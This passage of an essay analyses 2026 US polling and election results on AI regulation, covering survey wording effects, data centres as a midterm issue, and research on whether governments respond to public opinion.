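Others may support safety standards because they worry about different dangers, such as criminals using AI, or because they expect any powerful product to be tested. When 86% of people already support a measure, more fear can add at most 14 points. Perceived risk may matter more for measures with an obvious downside. Roniger's frightening article had its clearest advantage in support for a pause, and in the conjoint experiment, people who perceived more risk were more willing to put safety ahead of innovation.

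### What the autumn polls asked

Polls in September and October 2026 found that large majorities favored caution. CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports the AP-NORC poll results. The table shows the wording of the main questions and the responses.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
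| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac, September | Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, September | Importance of the United States establishing guardrails for AI | 74% very important, 17% somewhat |
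| Quinnipiac, September | What US companies should do about the pace of development, from four options | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, September–October | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Because the first question asks only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, the answers don't show that 73% expect a catastrophe.

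Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by splitting a sample at random. About 60% of one half agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of the other half agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. The two figures add up to more than 100%, which could not happen if everyone had a consistent view.

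Answers to Lundgren and Tallberg's general question may be biased toward agreement, because it asked people whether they agreed or disagreed that AI requires regulation. The same is true of polls that ask whether people agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC reduced this problem by offering people opposing answers.

A survey question can also inflate support by leaving out a policy's possible harms. In January 2003, Pew found that 68% of Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% favoured it.

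Quinnipiac's question on safety standards included a drawback, slower development, and 86% of respondents still said yes. But most Americans think AI is moving too fast, so many would count slower development as a benefit. The question would be a harder test of support if it replaced slower development with higher prices or a delayed cancer drug.

The downside that opponents of regulation raise most often is falling behind China, but neither Quinnipiac's question on standards nor AP-NORC's question on pace mentioned it. When AP-NORC separately asked about the importance of various goals, eight in ten people called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Mentioning China therefore probably would not turn most people against safety rules. However, respondents rated each goal on its own and did not have to choose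 between them, and Republicans considered competing with China more important than Democrats did.

A pollster could measure how the prospect of China pulling ahead affects support for safety standards by asking a random half of the sample about the standards alone, and the other half about the same standards "even if China then builds more powerful AI first". The conjoint experiment comes closest to this test, because respondents had to choose between safety and innovation. Americans chose safety, but the proposals described innovation in general terms and never mentioned a rival country.

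Participants in the conjoint experiment chose the proposal shown first 56% of the time, an advantage almost as large as that of safety over innovation. Random ordering kept this from distorting the results, but the preference for the first proposal suggests that many participants had weak preferences or weren't reading closely. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, although the findings were much the same without them.

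Wording may matter even more when a poll describes an actual bill. In 2024, a poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, found 77% support for requiring safety tests. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support and 46% opposition. The Chamber's question stressed a new state agency, heavy fines and companies leaving California. A real campaign would expose voters to both sides' descriptions.

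### AI as a voting issue

Broad support has not made AI a priority for most voters. AI ranked low in Seismic's five-country survey of June 2025, and it remained a low priority in the United States through the summer of 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* records what Americans name as the country's main problem. The closest category to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, never rose above 1% between April and September, a period that included the Hugging Face break-in and the company leaders' warnings. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so someone who feared losing her job to it might be counted under unemployment.

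Before the November 2026 elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

Yet AI's data centres became a prominent campaign issue, and different polls seemed to show that they mattered a great deal or hardly at all:

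- In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).
- After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, describes his findings.
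- Exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major factors in their vote but name only one as their top issue. *Reason* points out that people mainly worry that data centres will raise electricity prices. A woman who blames a data centre for her electricity bill might call data centres a major factor in her vote and still name the cost of living as her top issue.

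Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. *Reason*'s count, published the day after the vote, had two losses instead of one. These results are strong evidence that voters oppose data centres but weak evidence that they prioritise the issue, because they didn't have to weigh AI against anything else. Someone who mildly disliked data centres could vote against one without sacrificing her other goals.

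CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats in elections between candidates. Most Republicans also opposed having one built in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Their opposition didn't outweigh their other reasons for supporting their party.

Campaigning on the issue didn't clearly help either. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Candidates on both sides had turned against data centres, which may have made it hard to gain an advantage. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to campaign on the issue.

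These votes are also weak evidence of how people view loss of control or extinction from AI. The AI danger that drew the most votes in 2026 was one people could see near their homes. They objected to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In Buchanan's focus groups, some called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used to collect personal information. The law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, but a resident who votes to protect her town's water may have no opinion on safety tests for AI models.

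### Why AI had not divided voters

Political parties often raise an issue's profile by taking opposite sides on it, but for years they hardly did so with AI. Battiston and colleagues studied why in late 2024. Some participants read the pessimistic statement, others read an optimistic one that promised growth and new jobs, and others read a balanced one. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. Everyone then chose whether to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

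The topic seemed able to mobilise people, since 45% of the control group were willing to sign one of the petitions. But the optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. A politician who talked about AI would therefore have gained no signatures and might have lost some.

The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic one reduced it among pessimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that parties have little to gain from extreme positions on AI when voters move toward the middle. They add that nobody yet knows who will win or lose most from AI,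 so parties don't know which voters to appeal to.

The experiment may understate how much real politicians could divide people, because its statements came from an unnamed, fictitious politician. A Republican who reads that "a politician" wants to restrain AI can judge the idea on its merits. If she hears that her party's leader opposes it, she may reject it out of loyalty. The statements were also about jobs, and a debate about whether to halt dangerous research might go differently.

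The effects also did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. The effect of a single speech is a poor guide to the effect that years of party conflict would have.

The petitions also show that stated intentions can be a poor guide to action. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only around 3% did when given a link at the end of the survey.

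By the 2026 elections, parties had begun to campaign on AI, at least on the issue of data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on them. But Mills reports that Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes. That fits Battiston and colleagues' finding that attention to AI need not split voters, though a planned data centre may unite neighbours in a way that a federal AI law would not.

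### Whether governments follow opinion

Research on American policy finds that governments respond to public opinion, but unreliably. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 changes in public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies across the US states with opinion in each state. Policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on issues that had received more attention.

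Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed federal policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence once the views of affluent Americans and interest groups were accounted for. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people wanted the same thing in about nine in ten cases. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time.

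The people with the most influence may have a weaker preference for AI safety over innovation than other people do. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points smaller, but it was more in favor of rules written by governments instead of companies. A government that listened mainly to this group would face less pressure to put safety first. This comparison was not part of the study's original plan.

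If the 43% figure applied to AI, a safety law with 80% support would still be more likely to fail than to pass. But Gilens and Page averaged over many issues, from tax cuts to foreign aid, and AI may not be typical of them. AI companies are rich, and Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched. However, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that groups favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories that year.

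AI laws so far provide little evidence of how public opinion affects regulation. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so governments can start to regulate AI without much public pressure. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a narrower AI safety bill a year later. Polls generally showed support for regulation throughout, so opinion alone can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

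The same problem affects AI policy more widely. To find out whether opinion influences which laws pass, researchers need to compare popular proposals with unpopular ones, which is hard if nearly every proposed AI rule has majority support. Opinion may also follow politics. Company leaders and politicians who warn about AI may alarm the public while preparing new laws, and those laws would then look like a response to public alarm.

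Data centres provide the clearest signs of politicians reacting to voters. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noticed that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. He took this as a response to public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling. By contrast, voters decided the local ballot measures themselves, without needing any politician to respond.

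Researchers can't randomly assign public opinion, but they can test its influence on politicians by randomly choosing which of them learn about it. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' views. A similar experiment on an AI safety bill could show whether legislators ignore the public's support for regulation or don't know how strong it is.
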